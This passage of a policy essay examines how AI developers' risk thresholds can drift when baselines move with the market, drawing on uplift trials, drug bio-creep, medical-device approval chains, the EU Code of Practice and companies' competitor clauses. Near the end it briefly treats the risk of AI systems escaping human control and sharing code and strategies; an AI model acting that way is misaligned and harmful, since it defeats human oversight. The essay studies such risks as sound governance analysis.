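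In the cell culture trial, the controls left only about 45 points of possible improvement, and the models supplied 30 per cent of it. Sonnet 4 supplied 23 per cent of the improvement available on the written plan, though its ratio of 1.7 makes the cell culture result look weak. The tasks and scales are too different to rank the results, and a ranking by ratio alone would be misleading. The ratio would also be useless as a trigger for cell culture, because no model could reach even Anthropic's lower bar of 2.8.

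### What "internet only" means

Most of these trials compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet, but the internet has changed. In its 2024 study, OpenAI told the control group that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including Google's experimental AI search, and a proctor watched the biologists' screens. A year and a half later, a search engine could show an AI-written answer to people who had not asked for one.

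Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block AI answers in search results, along with the chatbots' own websites. Zhang and colleagues had their controls search in Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI answer. Gupta and colleagues say their controls used a traditional search engine. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic mentions only "basic internet resources" and does not say whether the controls saw AI answers. If they did, their score of 25 per cent reflects some help from AI, and the ratio of 2.53 understates the uplift over an internet without AI.

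Blocking AI answers in search results makes the control group less realistic. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a trial with programming students, blocked them deliberately, while acknowledging that students normally search with the AI features on. Blocking is right if the company has chosen a counterfactual baseline, but a moving baseline requires leaving the answers on. If a company's framework refers to the tools of 2021, giving the controls an ordinary search engine would test a different rule from the one the company published.

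Controls can also get hold of AI that the researchers meant to withhold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours or hear about the tasks from one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this contamination and notes that it makes the measured effect smaller. If a share c of the controls get the model's full benefit, the control group's success rate becomes:

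(1 − c)p<sub>0</sub> + cp<sub>1</sub>

Suppose 5 per cent of people would succeed without the model and 40 per cent with it, and a fifth of the controls secretly use it. The control group's success rate rises to 12 per cent. The difference between the groups falls from 35 points to 28, and the ratio of their success rates falls from 8 to 3.3. A rule that requires a ratio of 5 would have fired if no controls had used the model, but it doesn't fire here. With a fifth of the controls using the model, the ratio could never exceed 5, even if nobody could do the task without it.

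In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Others may have cheated without admitting it, but cheating would have to be far more common to hide a large effect.

### Rebuilding the tools of 2021

A company with a 2021 baseline has to estimate what people could have done with tools that have since changed. It can attempt this in three ways.

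**Frozen tools.** To keep out everything that appeared after 2021, the researchers give the control group archived websites, old textbooks and old software on computers without an internet connection. But web archives have gaps, and the group would not have the search engine of 2021 to find things with. It would probably do worse than people did in 2021, and the trial would then overstate the uplift.

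Researchers can give the control group today's internet with the AI features blocked. This is much easier than recreating the internet of 2021, but the group can still use web pages written with AI and all the ordinary guides and videos published since 2021. This material helps the control group, which makes the measured uplift smaller.

The controls themselves may instead cause a trial to exaggerate the uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most trials to recruit college students who already know AI systems. Students who have relied on chatbots for years may search less skilfully than students did in 2021. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that controls may also become discouraged when they learn that the other group has AI, which exaggerates the uplift. The laboratory trial showed little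 sign of such discouragement. Its controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

**Historical controls.** The researchers reuse the results of an earlier control group. For example, the control group in OpenAI's 2024 study worked under a strict ban on AI, before AI answers were common in search results. New AI tools cannot affect a group that has already finished. But the researchers lose the benefit of random assignment. The old and new participants may differ in skill, pay or motivation, so the measured uplift could be too high or too low.

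Grading changes too. When Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, it used a ratio for Sonnet 3.7 that came from an updated version of Deloitte's grading scheme. A company that keeps its old controls' answers can have graders mark them again alongside the new ones. It also has to keep the tasks secret. Zhang and colleagues found that a few participants had discovered questions from two public tests online, which could give a new group an advantage the old one lacked.

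| Method | Main source of error | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen tools | The old internet is incomplete and hard to search | Too high |
| Blocked AI features | AI-written pages and other new material remain | Too low |
| | Controls are out of practice or discouraged | Too high |
| Historical controls | Different people, graders and conditions | Either direction |

For most companies, blocking AI features is probably the best of these options, because it preserves random assignment and the researchers can repeat it every year. Adding a second control group with unrestricted access to existing AI would make the trial more informative. Comparing the two control groups would show how much existing AI helps, and comparing the second control group with the people using the new model would show how much that model adds. But a third group requires more participants, and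 most of these trials had too few even for two groups.

### Tests with a fixed mark

A company can avoid control groups by testing the model alone and comparing its score with a fixed mark. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology problems. Experts who answered questions in their own specialities without AI averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic used that average as its threshold, and by May 2025 even its older Sonnet 3.7 had passed it.

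Such a test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. The experts' score does not rise when other companies release better chatbots, so it is close to an absolute threshold. Once every new model passes, however, the threshold no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones.

A company also can't tell from a high score how much a novice would gain. Zhang and colleagues gave the same test to novices, who averaged 5.1 per cent with only the internet and 27.7 per cent, or 5.4 times as much, when they also had AI models. The second score was slightly above the experts'. But on most of the tests for which they had the figures, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models, so people were not getting everything the models could offer. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial include the model on its own as a third condition, which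 would show this gap.

The gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work may be larger still. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only 5 per cent of the people who used them completed the core tasks. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

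Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a compromise between fixed tests and repeated trials. Researchers would use past trials to work out how test scores relate to uplift, then predict a new model's ratio from its scores, which would save a great deal of time. But the predictions would still be relative to the old trials' control groups, so they would not reflect any later improvement in ordinary tools. This is a flaw for any rule that refers to today's tools, though it suits a baseline fixed to a past year.

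A test without a control group can also have a moving baseline. Anthropic had no human scores for one set of questions about unusual biological engineering, so it compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7. The scores were similar, which the company took as weak evidence that Opus 4 was no more dangerous. It would not rely on this comparison to rule out the next level of danger, because models can cross an important threshold through a series of gradual changes that hide it.

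## How small steps can raise the total without firing the trigger

Suppose novices with ordinary tools and no AI score 10 out of 100 on a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. A company must add safeguards to any new model that raises the score by more than 10 points. Developers release five models over a few years, and novices who use them score 18, 26, 34, 42 and 50.

| Model | Score | Points above the best earlier tools | Points above tools without AI |
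|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Third | 34 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Fifth | 50 | 8 | 40 |

If the baseline is whatever is already on the market, each model adds only 8 points and the trigger never fires. If the baseline stays at 10, the trigger fires at the second model. By the fifth, novices score 40 points more than they did without AI, four times the increase meant to require safeguards. The moving baseline allows this permissive drift without anyone breaking the rule.

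The same thing in symbols, with m for the margin:

- the moving rule fires when c<sub>n</sub> − c<sub>n−1</sub> > m
- the pegged rule fires when c<sub>n</sub> − c<sub>0</sub> > m

Here c<sub>n</sub> is the score with the nth model and c<sub>0</sub> is the score without AI. The total rise, c<sub>n</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>, is the sum of the steps. If every step is just under the margin m, the total after n releases can be almost n × m without the moving rule ever firing. With a margin of 10 points, nine releases could raise novices' scores from 10 to nearly 100.

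### What keeps the steps small

The size of a step depends partly on how often developers release. A developer that goes from 10 to 42 in a year and releases one model at the end adds 32 points and fires the trigger. If the same developer releases four models over the year, each adding 8 points, none fires it. The developer may have ordinary commercial reasons for releasing more often.

Competition also shrinks the steps. Suppose one company made the first, third and fifth models in the table and a rival made the other two. The company's third model adds 16 points over its own previous model, which is enough to fire the trigger. But it adds only 8 points if the rule measures it against the whole market, because the rival's model came out in between.

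A large jump interrupts the series of small steps, but only once. If the third model had scored 45 instead of 34, it would have added 19 points, and the company would have had to add safeguards before releasing it. The next model's uplift would then depend on whether assessors set the baseline with or without those safeguards. If novices using the safeguarded model score only 28, the baseline should be 28, because that is what people can do with the released version. A new model that scores 50 without safeguards then adds 22 points. If the assessors instead use the unguarded score of 45 as the baseline, the new model adds only 5, and small steps can again raise the total without firing the trigger.

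The jump may also come from a developer who has no trigger rule. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible developers could release risky models and shift the baseline for everyone else. In the example, somebody might release the 45-point model online without safeguards. The baseline would then really be 45, and a careful company's next model, at 50, would easily pass.

An absolute cap of 40 points would stop the chain in the example, because the fourth model would need safeguards however little it added to the third. Updating the baseline less often would also help. If a company had to compare each new model with the last one that had a full safety assessment, several small steps would soon add up to more than the margin.

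### Margins that multiply

Rules that state the margin as a ratio drift differently. The first model in the example scores 1.8 times as high as the tools without AI, but the fifth scores only 1.19 times as high as the fourth, although both add 8 points. A rule that fires at 1.5 times the baseline would fire for the first model but not for the other four. It would also allow larger steps in points as the baseline rose. Once the baseline was 50, a model could score almost 75 without firing the trigger.

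If each release can multiply the score by almost r, then n releases can multiply it by almost r<sup>n</sup>. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold from the AI company Magic, which would treat a model as critical if, among other things, it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about) by a factor of at least ten. Suppose finding one costs $1 million without AI. One model cuts the cost to $200,000 and the next cuts it to $40,000. Attackers now pay a twenty-fifth of the original cost, but each model has cut it only fivefold. The second model meets Magic's condition if the baseline is the cost without AI, but not if it is the cost with the first model's help, and the wording doesn't specify which baseline applies.

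A baseline can also move when the threshold doesn't mention other AI models. Several of Meta's cyber thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues quote them, concern attacks that a model could automate for much less than the black-market price of similar services. If criminals use AI to offer those services more cheaply, the black-market price falls, and the next model has to automate the attacks for even less to meet the definition.

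### Who has to prove what

So far the example has assumed that testers measure each step exactly. In a real trial with a standard error of 3 points, they might measure a true step of 8 points as 5 or 11. The chance that the trigger fires for such a model then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

| The company must add safeguards if | Chance that the trigger fires |
|---|---|
| its best estimate is above 10 points | 25% |
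| it cannot rule out more than 10 points, with 95% confidence | 84% |
| the trial proves more than 10 points, with 95% confidence | 1% |

Under the first rule, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of five such models will fire the trigger by luck. Under the second, the chain would probably end by the second release. Under the third, it could continue almost indefinitely.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that developers could compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger trial to narrow it. This would make drift much harder, because a company could no longer clear a model by running a trial too small to detect anything. But drift would still be possible, because a large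 enough trial could show conclusively that each step was 8 points, which is below the threshold.

### Drugs that are almost as good

Medical statisticians have worried about the same kind of chain for decades. When a disease already has an effective treatment, giving half the patients in a trial a placebo is often unethical, so researchers instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. A slightly weaker drug may be worth having if it is cheaper or has milder side effects.

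If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, small losses can add up until a newly accepted drug works no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Suppose the original drug cures 10 more patients in every hundred than a placebo would, and regulators accept a new drug if it cures at most 3 fewer than the current standard. A second drug cures 7.5 more than a placebo, a third 5 more, a fourth 2.5 more, and a fifth no more. Regulators accept each one because it cures only 2.5 fewer than the drug before it.

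In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials to find out when bio-creep occurs. They varied the spread of the new drugs' effects, the choice of comparison drug, how researchers handled uncertainty about that drug's effect, and whether its effect changed from one trial to the next. Bio-creep was rare except when the comparison drug's effect changed between trials.

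Because the new trial has no placebo group, researchers normally rely on the constancy assumption, which is that the comparison drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. But an antibiotic, for example, might have lost most of its effect since then because bacteria have become resistant to it. A new drug that nearly matches it may then be little better than a placebo, and researchers won't be able to tell from the trial.

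Whether bio-creep is "rare" also depends on how it is defined. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted approvals of drugs that were no better than a placebo. In the example above, only the fifth drug would qualify, because the fourth still cures a few people despite losing three-quarters of the original benefit. Odem-Davis and Fleming's *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) examines a stricter standard, under which a new drug must preserve some proportion of the comparison drug's effect. The benefit can still erode under this standard if researchers keep replacing the comparison drug. If each drug keeps at least half the effect of the last, four replacements can reduce 10 extra cures to well under one, which is technically still better than a placebo.

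The simulations are mildly reassuring about drugs but less so about AI. New drugs are sometimes better than the old ones and sometimes worse, so it would take a run of bad luck for small losses to add up. AI developers try to make every model more capable than the last, so the steps tend to go in the same direction, which is the worst case for a moving baseline. Drug companies must also show that their product is not much worse than an existing drug, whereas some AI rules fire only if a trial shows that a model is dangerous.

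The constancy assumption has an AI counterpart too. Suppose novices scored 18 with a model when it came out, but score 24 with it two years later because they have become better at using it and it now connects to useful software. If novices score 32 with a new model, it adds 8 points to the current baseline, but the score has risen by 14 since the first model's assessment. The baseline has moved partly because of a release and partly because of later gains in skill and software.

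One proposed remedy for bio-creep is to compare every new drug with the best one available, which keeps the standard from falling, although nobody requires companies to do this. The equivalent for AI would be to compare each new model with the least dangerous alternative, such as tools without AI. A baseline that includes the most dangerous model on the market instead sets the easiest standard to meet.

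Carelessness can also help a product pass a non-inferiority trial. If many patients skip their doses, two drugs of different strength will look more alike. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot likewise make the two groups in an uplift trial look more alike.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

American rules for medical devices allow an even longer chain. A manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without a clinical trial if it shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by being equivalent to an older device. The chains start with devices sold before the 1976 law, most of which never had to prove anything to the regulator.

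*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traced one of these chains for a hip replacement made by DePuy, which recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The implant's ancestry included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. Surgeons had long since stopped using some of the early metal-on-metal designs because they failed too often.

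Designers of hip implants changed the size, shape and materials, and combined features from different earlier devices, rather than raising a single score by 8 points with each generation. A device could be similar to its predecessors in each respect and still wear out in a way that none of them had. This is arguably a better analogy for AI than the numerical example, because a new AI model also differs from the last in several ways at once. An assessor who compares only a few test scores might miss a dangerous combination.

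The family tree also shows the danger of keeping a failed reference. A manufacturer could cite a predicate device whose maker had voluntarily withdrawn it, so new devices could still be compared with a design that surgeons no longer used.

### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a provision that looks rather like substantial equivalence. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, they need not bring in independent evaluators or publish a summary of the model's safety report.

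To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way for a serious harm to happen. Its scores on suitable quick benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. Developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the measurements and the reference model.

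On the most natural reading of the code, a model that qualified by comparison cannot serve as the reference for the next one. A model released after the code's publication in July 2025 can be a reference only if it has gone through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. When a model qualifies by comparison, its developer has skipped or shortened parts of that assessment. The code implies this, because it requires the developer to complete the missing parts if the reference model loses its status and no other model can replace it.

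Suppose a fully assessed model scores 26 and assessors treat a difference of 1 point as negligible. Under the European rule, a hundred later models could get the lighter treatment, but none could score above 27, because each is compared with the fully assessed model. If each later model could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth could score 36.

The lighter duties also seem to have a modest purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical company that trains large, medium and small versions of Claude together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the others, it has little left to do for them. Comparing smaller models with a larger one in this way cannot produce drift.

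Some gaps remain. A model already on the market in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the code's full assessment, much as hip implants from before 1976 could start a chain. It must still meet the other conditions, including that the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and they decide for themselves which gains qualify. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. If the reference model already scores 100 per cent, no successor can score higher, so the developer has to detect any extra danger in some other way.

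The code prevents drift through the shortcut, but the largest gap is in the full assessment, where signatories define in their own frameworks what makes a risk acceptable. If a company does this by comparing each model with those already available, every new reference model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. If a reference model loses its status, the code gives the developer six months to find another or to assess the newer model fully.

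The AI Act's definitions also contain a moving baseline. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 could fall outside this definition in 2027 without becoming any less dangerous. The Act's threshold for training computation makes this less likely because it doesn't refer to other models.

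### The case against comparing with the market

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* applies drift to AI companies. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that if companies move towards post-AI baselines, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* credits them with comparing this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

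They want companies to say which kind of baseline they use, but do not ask every company to adopt a pre-AI one. They also want companies to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This last request is the hardest to meet, because a company's trigger rule usually applies only to its own models. A company can report truthfully that its model adds 8 points without knowing, or having to find out, the current total.

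The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep", and describes small increases from many models compounding over time. This is notable because the forum is an industry body and several of its members use moving baselines. But the forum treats creep as one side of a trade-off. On the other side, a company that keeps an old standard while others don't may fall behind and may be unable to maintain the standard for long.

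Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful for estimating marginal risk, but say it should never be the only comparison. With more models appearing each year, they think the practice could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The allowed total does grow exponentially if the rule uses a ratio, but with a fixed margin in points it grows by the same amount at each release. In both cases, the only upper limit is the top of the scale.

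Raman and colleagues are especially worried about open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them if the chain goes wrong. They therefore say that a developer must not justify an open release by pointing to its own previous one, a practice they call a "slippery slope" and bad policy. They also recommend lower thresholds for models intended for open release, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert.

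Lowering the threshold helps only if the baseline is fixed. In the example, cutting the margin from 10 points to 5 would catch every model with a step of 8, but developers could stay under it by releasing twice as often, in steps of 4.

Some guidance still recommends comparing a new model with what is already on the market. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to test an open-weight release against existing tools and closed models. Under the framework, the added risk is minimal if the release only offers what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The most intensive testing is reserved for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

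This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release changes today, but a proprietary model is a poor baseline for an open one. Suppose both models score 42 when tested without safeguards, but the proprietary model's filters limit its users to a score of 20. Judged by the tests, the open model adds nothing, yet people who remove its safeguards can now reach 42 instead of 20. The framework partly addresses this by asking developers to test again whenever the form of release changes.

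Raman and colleagues point out that models may interact, so testing them one at a time can understate the danger. One model might be good at planning an experiment and another at interpreting photographs of the results. If each adds 8 points alone but together they add 20, novices have gained more than the margin, yet neither model has fired the trigger.

### The thresholds that fired

Several triggers fired as models improved, which suggests drift is not the only factor. The table lists some that fired, or that companies treated as having fired, in 2025 and 2026.

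| When | Model | Danger | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Pegged to 2023 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | Pegged to 2021 |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks, High level | None stated, though it refers to "existing bottlenecks" |
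| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Cyberattacks, Critical level | None (absolute) |
| Reported in 2026 | Amazon's test model | Radiological weapons | Other public research or existing tools |

In the first two cases, the companies acted before they were sure. Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 as evidence that companies find it hard to assess even their own models. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, and applied them to ChatGPT agent the next month as a precaution.

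Astra followed a similar path at first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and less than a month later it concluded that the model had reached that level.

As worded, four of the five thresholds could shift only a little, or not at all, in response to other companies' releases. This fits the argument about drift, as does the numerical example, where the trigger fires early with the fixed baseline of 10 but never with the moving one. The record also shows that a trigger with a fixed baseline can work in practice, and that companies will sometimes act on it at some disadvantage to themselves.

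Moving baselines might not have failed in the same cases. OpenAI reported significant advances in Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so Astra may well have been a large enough jump to fire a trigger that compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. A precautionary company might also have acted under almost any wording, since "cannot rule out" requires much less evidence than proof does.

The Opus 4 trial illustrates the effect of a moving baseline. Its ratio of about 2.5 was high enough to worry Anthropic. If a model as good as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had already been the baseline, the ratio would have been only 1.5 (63 per cent against 42), and the same plans would have looked much less alarming. The comparison uses real scores, but it is hypothetical because Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4, and the groups were very small.

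Amazon is the exception to the pattern because its written rule has a moving baseline, with wording that could include rival models. In its trial, however, the control group had only a traditional search engine, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would work if testers applied it literally. A company can avoid drift this way for as long as its testers keep choosing the older tools.

The public record also covers triggers that fired more fully than those that did not. Companies announce that a trigger has fired because they have to explain new safeguards or a delay. They have much less reason to announce that a model came close to the threshold, or would have crossed it under a different baseline. Readers therefore cannot tell from a list of fired triggers how many others did not fire because the models were safe and how many because the baseline had risen.

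## When a competitor's model becomes the baseline

A competitor clause can also make a trigger rule more permissive without changing its threshold. When the trigger fires, the clause allows the company to apply weaker safeguards than it had promised if another developer has released a similar model with weaker ones.

A competitor clause gives a company more freedom to take risks when its competitors are reckless. Fisheries managers do the opposite. Before the Australian authority sets a quota, it subtracts the catch it expects from state-managed boats, so heavier fishing by those boats leaves less for its own fleet.

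Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen companies and laboratories with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft let those models affect whether a new model crosses a threshold, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let them affect the safeguards.

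### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025. It applies when another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards against the same danger, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
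- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The clause that allows this has conditions that make it narrower than Fortune's description suggests.

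The third condition stops companies from undercutting one another in turn, but they could all still lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. If that developer has released an open-weight model, that level may be close to zero, because users can remove most of the model's safeguards. Any filter would then be more protective, and only the first condition would still restrain OpenAI much. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the other developer improves.

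A less conspicuous passage in the framework may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. They do this as part of the ordinary review, and the passage doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public acknowledgement. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

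Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision about security against theft. Under that provision, it may adjust the security it recommends for a model if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The provision includes none of OpenAI's three conditions.

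### Anthropic's path from exception to rule

In September 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

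The October 2024 version set a much lower bar for relaxing safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to reduce it.

The justification for loosening the rules also changed. In 2023, it was that doing so in an emergency might help prevent a catastrophe. By 2024, it was enough that Anthropic's contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer, although OpenAI later made that promise. Anthropic could also loosen its rules based on a forecast of what the other developer was about to do.

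Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further by separating the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it had previously committed to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. It no longer promises to follow all the industry recommendations alone. It argues that society is exposed to the combined risk from every developer, and that if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the company that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research.

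This account slightly exaggerates the change. The 2024 clause had already made Anthropic's promise depend on its rivals as an exception, and the change made that dependence the general rule.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. This last reason would apply even without competitors, because a company that cannot meet a security standard would have to revise its promise or stop.

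GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about such constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic has put some limits on its use of marginal risk. Its regular risk reports must assess the absolute risk that remains from its models after safeguards. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on its own small contribution to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

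- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for a company to report a series of small additions to risk without ever mentioning the total, but they do not cap the risk.

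### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A, which Anthropic added to the policy in version 3.0, contains commitments for three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
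| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The word "every" in the second situation matters because if Anthropic is in a close race and even one competitor is careless, neither promise to delay applies. The company would also be most tempted then to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

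The third commitment can make safeguards stricter over time, because the best competitor sets the standard. European transport regulation has a similar principle, which Williams and colleagues cite by its French acronym, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause makes the same kind of comparison, but with a less careful company.

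### The case for lowering safeguards

The companies' argument is strongest when the competing model is equally capable and free to download. Suppose a company's safeguards block all 200 people a year who would otherwise misuse its model. If no comparable model is available, the safeguards prevent 200 attempts. If 95 per cent of those people switch to a free model that is just as useful to them, the safeguards prevent only ten.

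The company's safeguards still have all their drawbacks. Filters block some harmless questions from biologists, and testing delays releases. Computing costs can also be large. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent more computing power. The company might prevent more harm by spending the money on vaccines or on repairing vulnerable software.

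Strict safeguards could increase total risk. If they make a product slower or more annoying, customers may move to a careless rival, which then earns more money to build its next model.

This reasoning is in good faith, and it may be correct for some safeguards. But the company may not have the facts it needs to tell whether it is correct in a particular case.

### What a company would have to verify

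Williams and colleagues divide the decision into three steps. The company must establish that the other model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Mistakes are easy at every step. A rival may overstate what its model can do or use tests that are not comparable. It may keep some of its safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot always infer them from the model's answers. Two companies can also get similar protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

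If a company were right 80 per cent of the time at each of the three steps, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51 per cent of the time. Real errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has reasons to think its own safeguards are strong and its competitor's are weak.

These difficulties are greatest when the competitor keeps its model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. This makes the first two steps much easier, but the third remains hard.

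### Which risks would stay the same

For misuse, the third step depends on how attackers would behave. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay constant, and they doubt that any of them does.

| Condition | How it could fail | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model | They try a better-known model first | Questionable |
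| Attackers can switch to it easily | It needs powerful computers or technical skill | Questionable |
| Using both models together gives no extra help | The models have different strengths | Unlikely |

In the example of 200 attackers, the safeguards prevent ten attempts a year if 95 per cent of blocked users switch, and 80 if only 60 per cent do. The case for lowering the safeguards therefore depends heavily on the share of blocked users who switch, which a company can hardly measure.

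Accidents are different because the people harmed are ordinary users, who are not looking for the most dangerous model. Suppose a fault makes a chatbot give advice that seriously injures one user in a million. A careless company with 50 million users injures 50 people. If a second company with 100 million users then drops the safeguard that prevents the fault, it injures another 100 people, and the first company's carelessness doesn't offset any of those injuries.

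The risk that AI systems escape human control also grows with the number of models. If each of ten models independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would increase the danger.

The assumption of independence is questionable because developers use similar methods. If all ten models would fail for the same reason or not at all, the total risk stays at 1 per cent. The true figure is probably between that and the figure for independent failures, although more competitors may also mean more pressure to take risks. A competitor clause is therefore easiest to defend for misuse of an openly available capability, and much harder for accidents or loss of control.

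### When everyone uses the same excuse

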